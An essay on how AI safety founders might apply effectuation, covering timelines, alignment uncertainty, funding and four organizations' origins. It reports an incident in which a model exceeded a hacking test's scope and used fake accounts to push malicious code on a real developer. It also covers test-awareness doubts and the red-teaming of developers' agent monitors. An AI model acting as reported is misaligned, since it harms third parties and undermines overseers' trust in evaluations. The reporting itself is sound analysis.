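Before the course, the three groups in Messinese's study averaged between 3.1 and 3.3, on a scale from 0 to 5, for building on their own skills, knowledge and contacts. They averaged between 2.2 and 2.6 for affordable loss, but only about 1.1 for making agreements with customers, suppliers or competitors. Beginners already seem to follow the bird-in-hand principle fairly well without training. They mostly lack partners, which are hard to find in eight online sessions during a pandemic. Messinese acknowledges that the lockdown may have made it harder to meet potential partners, though the instructors also taught founders how to approach them online.

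His chapter does not report whether effectual training raised these scores. If it did not, the effectual group's revenue might have been low because the course failed to teach the method, rather than because the method doesn't work. Camuffo and colleagues handled this better in their four trials by measuring how scientifically founders behaved and using those scores to estimate the effect of actually adopting the approach.

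A smaller experiment in Uganda suggests that at least one part of effectuation is quick to teach. In *The Effectiveness of the Effectuation Approach on Opportunity Identification and Pursuit* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 43 small-business owners to one of two courses. One taught them to look for opportunities in the means they already had, and the other taught creative techniques such as brainstorming and combining distant ideas. Both courses helped, but owners taught to start from their means had larger increases in both the number of opportunities they found and the number they pursued.

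This is encouraging, since people often assume that thinking about what they already have will limit their imagination. But 43 people is a small sample, and more opportunities are not necessarily better ones. The owners also had premises, customers or stock to work with, so someone with no business and few contacts might get less from the exercise.

The Italian results are still relevant to a beginner, who can take a course or read a book on effectuation but can't choose to have an expert's experience. For her, the modest results of short courses are a better guide than the experts' success.

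### Is quitting late a mistake?

In the thesis, more of the effectual founders kept going than in the control group, but their average revenue was about the same, so their persistence seems unprofitable. Messinese suggests that effectual founders may do better in the long run, once they have had time to turn bad ideas into good ones, but he leaves the question open. A follow-up of about a year is long enough to see many start-ups close, but short for judging a method that is supposed to create new markets.

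What a founder gives up by persisting matters as much as the result. The effectual teams worked about 15 hours a week per person at the start of the trial, so five more weeks would take about 75 hours of a founder's time. That may be a small loss if she enjoys the work and spends little money, but a large one if she has turned down a good job. Messinese's model accounts for part of this, because a founder with less to lose needs less confidence to go ahead. But he did not measure what founders spent or lost, so the trial can't test Sarasvathy's claim that effectual founders lose little when they fail. A founder who quits early after paying for expensive tests may lose more than one who drifts on for months while spending little.

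Quitting late can also make money for founders as a group even when most of them lose money by it. Suppose 100 founders receive bad news, and five of their ideas would eventually earn €50,000 each while the rest would earn nothing. If carrying on costs each founder €1,000, the group spends €100,000 to earn €250,000. If it costs €5,000, the group spends €500,000 for the same return. An investor with a share in all 100 companies should want the founders to persist in the first case and quit in the second. A founder has only one company and will probably lose her €1,000 even in the first case, so the amount has to be one she can afford to lose.

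Camuffo and colleagues accept that no method is best everywhere. They write that effectuation may work better than testing hypotheses when goals, partners and markets are all changing together. This is a significant concession, since they have spent years promoting the scientific approach, though they offer it as a possibility for researchers to test. They also note that a fairly small group of scholars, including themselves, produced much of the evidence for their method.

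Persistence makes most sense when the founder can act on the bad news. Talia's founder learned that small brands did not want to join another platform. An effectual founder might have asked those brands what they wanted, and perhaps started photographing their clothes or handling their deliveries. Someone who keeps offering the same swimsuits after customers have rejected them is only hoping that the customers will change their minds. The researchers planned to record how often founders made major changes to their ideas, which would have helped separate these two kinds of persistence. But the thesis does not report whether the effectual founders who kept going were changing their ideas or repeating them.

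## How much can an AI safety founder predict or influence?

Effectuation suits founders who face an unknowable future, have no settled goals and can't tell which information matters, but can change the environment they work in. Founders of AI safety organizations only partly fit this description. They can't forecast when very capable AI will arrive or how hard it will be to align, but they can forecast some of the demand for their work over the next year or two. Their purpose is fixed, although their product can change. They can influence AI developers' practices much more easily than the speed of their work.

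### When will very capable AI arrive?

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey covered AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

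Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. A founder who relied on these estimates would need a strategy that made sense whether she had 13 years or 40.

People at AI companies expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which develops Claude.

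| Who answered in 2026 | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| AI experts | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time | 2030 (median) |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2028 (median) |
| Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91 percent expect it by 2030 |
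| US adults | The same | 39 percent expect it by 2030 |

These answers concern different milestones, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. An AI system could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and still be worse than a good lawyer. But Anthropic's staff and the public disagreed widely on the same question, despite having similar views of what AI can already do. The staff work with the technology every day, which is a reason to take them seriously, but people who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to join an AI company.

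In November 2026, new evidence moved many forecasters toward earlier dates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how researchers analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

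In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that this points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. She works at METR but did not work on the study. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

Her calculation also shows how much such forecasts depend on assumptions. AI capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate while capabilities grow twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes the two matter equally. In that case, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She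 settles on roughly ten times, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If computing power mattered three times as much as labor, the same speed-up would take between 16 and 81 times as much labor, and further acceleration would be much harder. A founder has no good way to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

Specialists have also repeatedly changed their minds about when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks published forecasts, shows that forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. A founder who revised her strategy to follow them would have reversed it twice in about three years.

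Forecasters do assign probabilities, so this isn't quite Knightian uncertainty. Even their wide ranges rule out some strategies. For example, a research program that would produce nothing useful before 2060 looks like a poor bet under almost any forecast. But a founder who needs to know whether she has three years or thirty won't find an answer that most experts accept.

### How hard is alignment?

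Experts have even less evidence for judging how hard it will be to make AI systems do what people intend. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a hacking test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

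Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were more aware that they were being tested. If training explains the improvement, developers may be able to solve much of the problem by doing more of what they already do. But if the models improved because they were more aware of being tested, good test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

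METR's reviewers had similar doubts about Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, in which the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their reason matters more to a founder than their conclusion, because limited ability will protect people less as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation of its analysis that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

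Nobody has a settled method for resolving such disputes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or just better at those tests. Forecasters can at least compare their timelines with years of measurements. Alignment has no equivalent, so its difficulty is closer to Knightian uncertainty.

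### What can a founder forecast?

A founder can know roughly what next year's models will be able to do without knowing when AI will outperform every professional. METR measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted as the time a human programmer would need. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that this length rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

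METR originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months. Extrapolating from o1 at that rate would have given tasks of 2 hours and 40 minutes by February 2026, less than a quarter of the actual figure. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length doubled about every 3.5 months for more recent models. Extrapolating at that rate would have given 10 hours and 40 minutes, which is quite close. The comparison is biased toward the faster rate, though, because METR estimated that rate partly from models released during the same 14 months.

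The direction of the trend has been reliable, but its speed has surprised even people who study it. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year models would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard that gives shorter lengths. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

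Someone starting an organization that tests AI models can use this trend. She can assume that her current tests will soon be too easy and start work on much harder ones, whatever she believes about 2050. She should be more careful about applying the trend to other abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Judging whether a model is honest is one such task.

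A founder also knows some dates in advance because legislators have set them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits every year starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A founder who wants to audit AI companies therefore knows when her first customers will need an auditor, and there are so few large developers that she could name most of them from memory.

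She can't be sure these dates will hold. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have overridden much state law on AI. Even if the Illinois requirement survives, developers may prefer a large accounting firm to a new nonprofit. The law makes it likely that somebody will sell audits in 2028, but the founder still needs a developer to choose her nonprofit.

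### Do founders know which information matters?

Isotropy, the inability to tell in advance which facts matter, applies less well to AI safety founders. They often know what they want to find out, such as how capable the unreleased models are, how much research those models already do, and what the developers' monitoring misses. Their problem is that developers keep most of this secret.

For example, METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who saw only public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and had otherwise kept to its old pace. Data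 on unreleased models made that view much harder to defend.

A founder in this position needs access to information held inside companies, but she doesn't need to treat every fact as equally doubtful. Her need for access gives her a reason to work with partners, one that the Curry in a Hurry chef doesn't have. The chef can find out whether office workers like her food by selling them lunch, but an outsider can learn how a company monitors its unreleased models only if somebody inside tells her or lets her look.

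Some isotropy remains even with full access, because researchers who can see every alignment score still don't know which scores, if any, will predict how a much more capable model behaves.

### Working with a fixed purpose

Commercial founders can end up selling almost anything. Viaweb's founders switched from art galleries to online shops, and nobody considered it a betrayal. AI safety founders have less freedom. A founder who knows how to test whether AI models deceive people could sell tests to developers, train government inspectors, give away her software or help write a standard. But suppose a bank offers her a large contract to check that its customer service chatbot is polite. If she built her company around that work, she might do very well and still have abandoned her reason for starting it.

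Her goals can still emerge from what partners offer, as when they help decide whether she sells tests or trains inspectors, but partners can't replace the aim of reducing serious harm with something more profitable. She therefore has to turn down some commitments that an ordinary effectual founder would welcome.

A fixed purpose also makes each commitment less informative. The chef achieves part of what she wanted as soon as the office manager pays for thirty lunches. But a founder who sells a deception test to a developer doesn't yet know whether anyone is safer. The developer might use the results to fix its model, or it might only want something reassuring to show regulators.

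To judge whether the sale served her purpose, she needs a theory of change, which is a stated chain of steps from her work to the result she wants. Hers might run as follows:

1. The test detects deception that the developer would otherwise have missed.
2. The developer delays the model and retrains it.
3. The retrained model is more honest, and not just better at passing the test.
4. The developer's competitors don't release an equally deceptive model in the meantime.

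If partners commit to buying what an AI safety founder offers, she doesn't have to forecast whether anyone will buy it. She still has to predict whether the purchase will do any good, and a signed contract doesn't confirm any step of that prediction.

A fixed purpose also doesn't settle which work a founder should choose. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic looks excellent to people who think alignment is difficult but within reach of the company's methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if alignment is well beyond those methods. One founder might therefore offer to test Anthropic's models while another with the same purpose campaigns to slow the company down. They would disagree about how hard alignment is, which neither of them can establish.

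### What can a small organization change?

An AI safety founder has the best chance of shaping her environment when she wants to change something specific, such as one company's procedures. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. They found that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI has since written, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, though it might have made this change anyway.

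Small organizations can also influence standards and policies. METR's staff helped write STREAM and AEF-1, two standards for AI evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In September 2023 METR published the basic components of a "responsible scaling policy," a plan for keeping safety measures in line with a model's abilities. By February 2025 it had listed safety policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is only moderate evidence of influence, since companies had other reasons to publish such policies, including pressure from governments and the public.

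Companies can also weaken a policy after adopting it, and an outside organization that helped write it usually can't make them keep it. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who objects that the third version of the company's policy dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

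METR is also an unusually favorable example. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, AI companies give it free access to their models, and its president, Chris Painter, has testified before a US Senate subcommittee. A new founder can't expect any of this, and organizations that tried to influence developers and failed are much harder to find. So METR's example shows that an outside group can change some of what developers do, but a beginner can't use it to estimate her own chances.

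The pace of AI development is much harder to influence. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic has deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, about 7,000 times what METR raised. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. One small organization can do very little about the cycle in which revenue pays for more computing power, which helps the companies build better models and earn more.

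Developers do sometimes slow down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which AI models misbehaved. Outside evaluators had helped document the incidents, which may have made the decision easier. But no founder could have planned on those incidents, and it would be unwise to build an organization that succeeds only if future incidents slow every developer down.

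Entrepreneurs in other fields also depend on things they can't control, but they can often succeed anyway. A chef can run a profitable food stall while the restaurant trade around her shrinks. An AI safety founder can hardly influence when the first dangerous model is released, but her purpose depends on it. If every developer adopts her test a year after that release, she will have built a successful organization without preventing the harm.

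## Have AI safety organizations been founded this way?

People starting AI safety organizations usually get causal advice, which is to decide what outcome they want and then work backward to what they should do. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a post on the LessWrong forum, calls this "backchaining." Its example starts with the goal of reducing the chance that superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. Two routes are to make such AI safer and to make it less likely that anyone builds it. A backchainer then asks what each route would require, and keeps asking until she reaches something she can do herself.

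The result is a theory of change. Its advocates sometimes contrast it with a "theory of action," which works forward from what a person already knows how to do. For instance, a professional writer worried about defense spending might write a book about it. The advocates warn against this approach, but it is close to the bird-in-hand principle.

Backchaining works in the opposite direction to effectuation, but it requires less prediction than a business plan does. The resulting theory of change is meant to expose plans that have no plausible route to success, and nobody expects it to come true in detail. A founder could use it to reject those plans and still let partners help decide which of the remaining projects she starts.

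*Two skillsets you need to launch an impactful AI safety project* (2026) combines the two approaches in a rough formula where impact equals adoption times effectiveness. Founders can work toward adoption as other entrepreneurs do, by trying things and seeing what people use. But they have to estimate effectiveness, which is how much good each use does, because by the time anyone can measure whether they prevented a catastrophe, it will be too late to act on the answer.

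Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, helped popularize AI safety. Someone who had read a magazine article about the expert entrepreneurs Sarasvathy studied once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement seemed to do a lot of top-down planning, and asked where a more "effectual" approach might make sense. One person replied that the movement was good at evaluating ideas but weak at generating them, which is what one would expect if people filter projects by working back from a goal.

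Another asked what the questioner was comparing the movement with. The movement's largest organizations sometimes recommend specific courses of action, but they also tell people to stay flexible, and they often change their own strategies from year to year in response to new data or changes in their resources. This is a fair objection to calling the movement top-down. But changing strategy because of new data may just be good planning, while changing it because different resources have become available is closer to effectuation.

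### How four organizations began

The histories of particular organizations are more detailed, but they come mostly from founders, who often told them while trying to recruit staff or attract donors. None of the four organizations below has failed. These cases can illustrate how effectuation might work in AI safety, but they cannot test whether it works, especially since a sympathetic reader can retell almost any founding as effectual.

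MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, began most like Curry in a Hurry. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran a paid trial that took ten hours a week for six weeks. As SERI MATS described it then, the organizers had one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and used his reading list. They found participants by asking the teachers of an existing course for recommendations. Participants who did well would go on to a two-month research program, which the organizers hoped to repeat if the research was good.

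Ryan Kidd was one of five people in that pilot. He had a physics PhD and had spent three or four years running an effective altruism group at his university. He told Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he met the organizers in Berkeley and gave them recommendations based on that experience. They invited him to help run the next round and then left, one of them to help start the Center for AI Safety. Kidd has run MATS with Christian Smith ever since. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he writes that without a workshop he attended that winter, he would probably have struggled to make the contacts that helped MATS grow.

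The main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), committed itself gradually. It recommended $195,000 for the pilot. Its grant page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists $1,008,127 for the second cohort, and the foundation then recommended $2,047,268 for the third. If the pilot had gone badly, it would have lost less than a tenth of what it later recommended for the third cohort. This fits affordable loss, but conventional investors also fund start-ups in stages.

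Kidd chose the mentors for the second round from people whose writing had influenced him or who worked in his office. Afterward this seemed arbitrary to him, and he worried that his choices could steer the whole field of AI safety, particularly as the program was growing from about 30 participants to 60. He handed the selection to a committee of experts, modeled on the people his main funder consulted. For a recent summer program, 30 advisers reviewed 275 would-be mentors, and MATS rejected about 80 percent of them.

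The program also changed. The pilot was for alignment theory, meaning reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments. Kidd has since described a growing shift toward experimental work. MATS still aimed to reduce risk from AI, but the mentors who joined changed what it taught, much as the office manager changed the chef's menu.

AE Studio started in 2016 with a much longer plan. Its founders would build a profitable software consultancy, start companies on the side, sell them, and put the money into brain-computer interfaces, which connect brains directly to machines. The interfaces were meant to eventually make people wise and capable enough to solve problems such as alignment. They had built a company of about 150 people and a team of neuroscientists when they concluded that AI was advancing too quickly for this plan, so they decided to work on alignment directly.

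What they did next looks more effectual. They asked what people who understood brains and machine learning could add to alignment, and published ten ideas, which they called first guesses. One was to study how the brain produces empathy and build something similar into AI. Another was to use brain signals as feedback when training models. They also offered small prizes for other people's ideas. The company had been encouraged by an earlier surprise, when two engineers with no background in alignment developed a framework for studying prompt injection (attacks that slip instructions into the text a model reads) and won a best paper award at a 2022 workshop.

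AE Studio had its own profits to spend, so a research project could have failed without threatening the company. Of the four organizations, it had the most freedom to lose money without asking anyone, though paying for research out of profits isn't the same as setting a limit on losses in advance.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had chosen its problem before it launched in London on May 29, 2023. According to Apollo Research (2023), its founders believed that deception, in which a model appears aligned but isn't, was among the most important steps in many routes to catastrophe. Its theory of change, included in a longer announcement, was that better detection would give alignment researchers more reliable feedback, show lawmakers and the public concrete failures, and give developers evidence about whether their models were deceptive. At best, developers could work repeatedly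 on a problem they would otherwise have to solve on the first attempt.

The founders also had a budget. They estimated they were $1.4 million short for the first year and could use another $7 million to $10 million in total. The next month, Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) recorded a start-up grant of $1,535,480, though the founders may already have counted some of it in their estimate.

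They had planned other things less firmly. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, had taken part in MATS the previous winter, and he recalls on its alumni page that participants could get to know one another and follow each other's research without committing to anything. Many of Apollo's first members had worked together before. They had not decided whether to become a nonprofit or a company with a public purpose. That would depend on donations and on whether they found a product that made AI safer. In the meantime they operated under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit. Their research plan was closer to the scientific approach than to effectuation, since they intended to scale up their early experiments on models' inner workings quickly and stop if the results were poor.

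The most explicit plan came from Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026. They started from the possibility of superintelligence within a few years and asked what would justify confidence in its alignment before anyone trained it. Their answer was a large organization that would pursue several lines of theory at once and use AI to automate much of the work. They aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant to date.

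Even so, Resolution's founders left part of the design open. They wrote that the final set of research areas would depend on the directors they recruited, who would have a lot of control over hiring and research in their own areas. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes one group that joined later. Its writer thinks that most AI safety research, including the team's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying it is generally a higher priority. Resolution was built to solve alignment quickly, so taking on a partner who doubts that this is possible is a good example of the crazy-quilt principle. However, Resolution already had its purpose and funding when the team joined.

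### Which decisions depended on forecasts?

A useful question for telling the causal decisions from the effectual ones is which forecast the founders would have had to stop believing to change their minds.

| Decision | What it depended on | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| MATS chooses mentors Kidd has read or met | Whom he knew and admired | Effectual |
| MATS sets up an expert committee | A belief that its choices would steer the field | Mostly causal |
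| AE Studio moves into alignment | A forecast that AI would arrive too soon for its original plan | Causal |
| AE Studio picks research topics | Its staff's existing skills | Mostly effectual |
| Apollo concentrates on deception | A belief that deception would play a part in many catastrophes | Causal |
| Apollo leaves its legal form open | Which donors and products turned up | Effectual |
| Resolution plans to grow quickly | Forecasts about superintelligence and automated research | Causal |
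| Resolution leaves its research areas open | Which directors joined | Effectual |

The founders mostly used forecasts to decide which problem mattered and how quickly to act. When deciding how to organize the work, they relied more on the people and skills they already had. This resembles the mixture of planning and experimenting that was associated with the best self-reported results in Smolka and colleagues' survey. Four organizations aren't enough to establish that the mixture had any effect.

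The kind of source may also affect the pattern. Someone writing a launch announcement has to convince donors that there is a plan, while someone reminiscing on a podcast can admit to picking mentors from the people in the office. MATS and Apollo might look more alike if Kidd had written a fundraising document, or if Apollo's founders had spent an hour explaining how they met. The MATS pilot announcement reduces this worry a little, because the organizers described their small first step at the time.

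Failed projects would be more informative, but podcasts rarely cover them. Kidd recalls that many groups started field-building projects in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, and he thinks MATS is one of the few that survived. Some of those that failed may also have started with one mentor and a reading list.

### The case for more founders

Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that AI safety needed more organizations because existing ones couldn't absorb the talented people who wanted to work on it. He thought the applicants in Apollo's latest hiring round could have staffed a handful of new groups. His best guess was that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method for these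 estimates and was biased as a recent founder.

Hobbhahn also worked backward from the size of the problem. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo program about 400,000, while he assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment. If alignment were as hard as those projects, the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. Doing that in 15 years would mean growing tenfold every five years. He expected powerful AI sooner than that and wanted much of the growth to come early, so he preferred a tenfold increase every two years.

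This is a causal argument, and its strength depends on the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows whether alignment needs 400,000 people or a few dozen with the right idea. His point about unused talent is stronger because it doesn't depend on that comparison. If capable people would otherwise do nothing for AI safety, a new organization that employs them can be worthwhile even with a low chance of success.

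Hobbhahn's advice on how to start is much more effectual. He suggested that two to five people work together for six months on independent funding, then disband without hard feelings if it doesn't go well. They wouldn't need a great research agenda at first, because they could replicate or extend other people's work and develop ideas as they went. He also thought many people would quickly join a new organization if one person committed to starting it. Someone could accept this advice while rejecting his estimate of how large the field should be.

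Two years later, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd blamed part of the shortage on the field giving researchers more prestige, better pay and easier access to advisers than it gives people who build organizations. The skeptical, cautious people who worry most about AI may also be less inclined to start them. He reported that applications from mentors to MATS were growing 1.5-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate, the field would be about six times its size in eight years, short of the 10 to 100 times that Kidd considers a reasonable ambition.

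Kidd said the post contained "a lot of hot takes" and acknowledged his conflict of interest. His growth figures suggest that something is holding the field back, but they don't show that it is a shortage of founders rather than, say, a shortage of experienced managers at existing organizations. Commenters also objected that incentives could pull new founders toward work that AI companies will pay for.

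He advises founders to write a one-page pitch or theory of change and show it to friends, forums and other founders. This combines the field's usual method with an effectual one. The founder starts with a goal and a route to it, but by circulating the page early may find a colleague or funder who wants to change both.

### Do funders want a plan or a person?

Founders had far more help available in 2026 than when MATS began. Kidd lists incubators such as Halcyon Futures, Seldon Lab and Catalyze Impact, and notes that Y Combinator has funded several AI security start-ups. Catalyze Impact has presented 11 new organizations, including Wiser Human, which expected to be a nonprofit but was still exploring ways to make a profit. Coefficient Giving spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion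 in 2026.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. *Project Tailwind* describes a search for "philanthropic founders," with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the terms.

| Stage | Amount | Period | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | Developing an idea, building a team and testing the approach |
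| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | Launching and expanding an organization |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not specified | Backing an outstanding founding team or an organization with a strong record |

The foundation asks applicants for a "compelling theory of change," but individuals can get pre-seed money before they have a legal entity, and ideas that aren't on the foundation's own list are welcome. It asks about applicants' track record and abilities as well as their vision. It encourages them to spend the early months talking to people already working on the problem, and accepts that they may decide to join an existing organization instead of starting one. A founder could spend this period much as the chef spends her second day, but the founder would have at least $200,000 and a salary.

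The foundation may require very little planning from people with exceptional reputations. It approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after their first conversation, which left little time to examine a detailed plan.

Other funders weigh plans and people differently. According to the 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and BlueDot Impact makes quick grants to people just getting started. The UK's AI Security Institute asked for more planning in its Alignment Project, which funds research rather than new organizations. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their theories of change,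 execution plans and budgets before choosing 60.

Funders who back people still need reasons to trust them. Kidd told Haimes that to get their first few months of funding, founders mostly need references from respected researchers and credible work. He recommended spending time in a hub such as Berkeley or London, where people share information they would never publish. Haimes, who lives in Colorado, doubted that this would help people who can't move much. Kidd suggested short residential programs and remote courses, but conceded that they couldn't fully replace living in a hub. Kitching and Rouse would recognize the problem, since a founder who can't afford a few months in Berkeley starts with fewer means for reasons that have little to do with her idea.

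Coefficient Giving also starts some projects itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance, writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that the foundation receives no promising applications for most of the work it would like to fund, such as better systems for reporting AI incidents and technology for verifying international treaties. Its staff therefore sometimes define a project, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it.

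The staff use causal logic to identify the gap, then let the founder adapt the project to her strengths and views. She gets a committed partner before she has done anything, which reverses the usual order of the effectual cycle, but the partner has already chosen the problem.

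## What happens when partners and funders shape the goal?

Effectuation gives partners a say in the goal in exchange for a commitment. *Bringing People to the Table in New Ventures* (Sarasvathy and Botha, 2022) illustrates this with a founder who plans to make a green widget and meets someone who would prefer a blue one. Before changing the color, an effectual founder asks what that person would contribute to make the widget blue, such as an advance order or an introduction to a supplier. She makes it blue if the person commits, and otherwise mostly ignores the preference.

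This is a good rule when the partner will use the widget himself. From his order, the founder learns which color to make and gets evidence that a blue widget is worth at least its price to him. A founder who wants to make things people value can roughly achieve that by following orders like this one, even if she never had a clear goal. Sarasvathy and Botha think lacking a clear vision may even be an asset, because it leaves partners free to propose things.

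In AI safety, the payer is usually a grantmaker or an AI company, while the intended beneficiary is the public. Suppose a foundation pays the Curry in a Hurry chef to cook for a school that nobody from the foundation visits. The payment shows that the foundation liked her proposal, but not that the children eat the food. The chef could check by looking at the plates. An AI safety founder often has no comparable check, because if a catastrophe doesn't happen, she can't tell whether she prevented it or it was never going to happen.

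Mumford and Zettinig (2022) argue in *Co-creation in effectuation processes* that researchers have paid little attention to how partners' values influence their commitments. Many AI safety donors probably give because of their values rather than for personal gain. Their sincerity makes them better partners in some ways, but it doesn't help them tell whether the work is effective.

### The missing market signal

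A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd's call for more founders, argues that safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and what people in the San Francisco Bay Area consider prestigious, which together take the place of a market. These sources overlap. Most of the best safety researchers work at AI companies, which gives the companies a lot of influence over what seems prestigious. A founder who wants to expand quickly needs money from Coefficient Giving, whose outlook the commenter considers close to Anthropic's. An ambitious founder who responds to this feedback will therefore tend to do work that AI companies want or at least don't mind.

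This argument rests mostly on incentives. The commenter gives one example, MATS, which a skeptic could accuse of spending scarce charitable money to train staff for extremely rich companies. There is some evidence against the argument, since Resolution depends on Coefficient Giving's money but still took on researchers who would put delaying superintelligence first.

Kidd agreed that it is easy to concentrate too much on fashionable research. He said that MATS picks some mentors for variety, appoints people with divergent views to the committee that selects mentors, and requires people to declare conflicts of interest. He expects the problem to shrink as the field grows, provided organizations keep up such practices.

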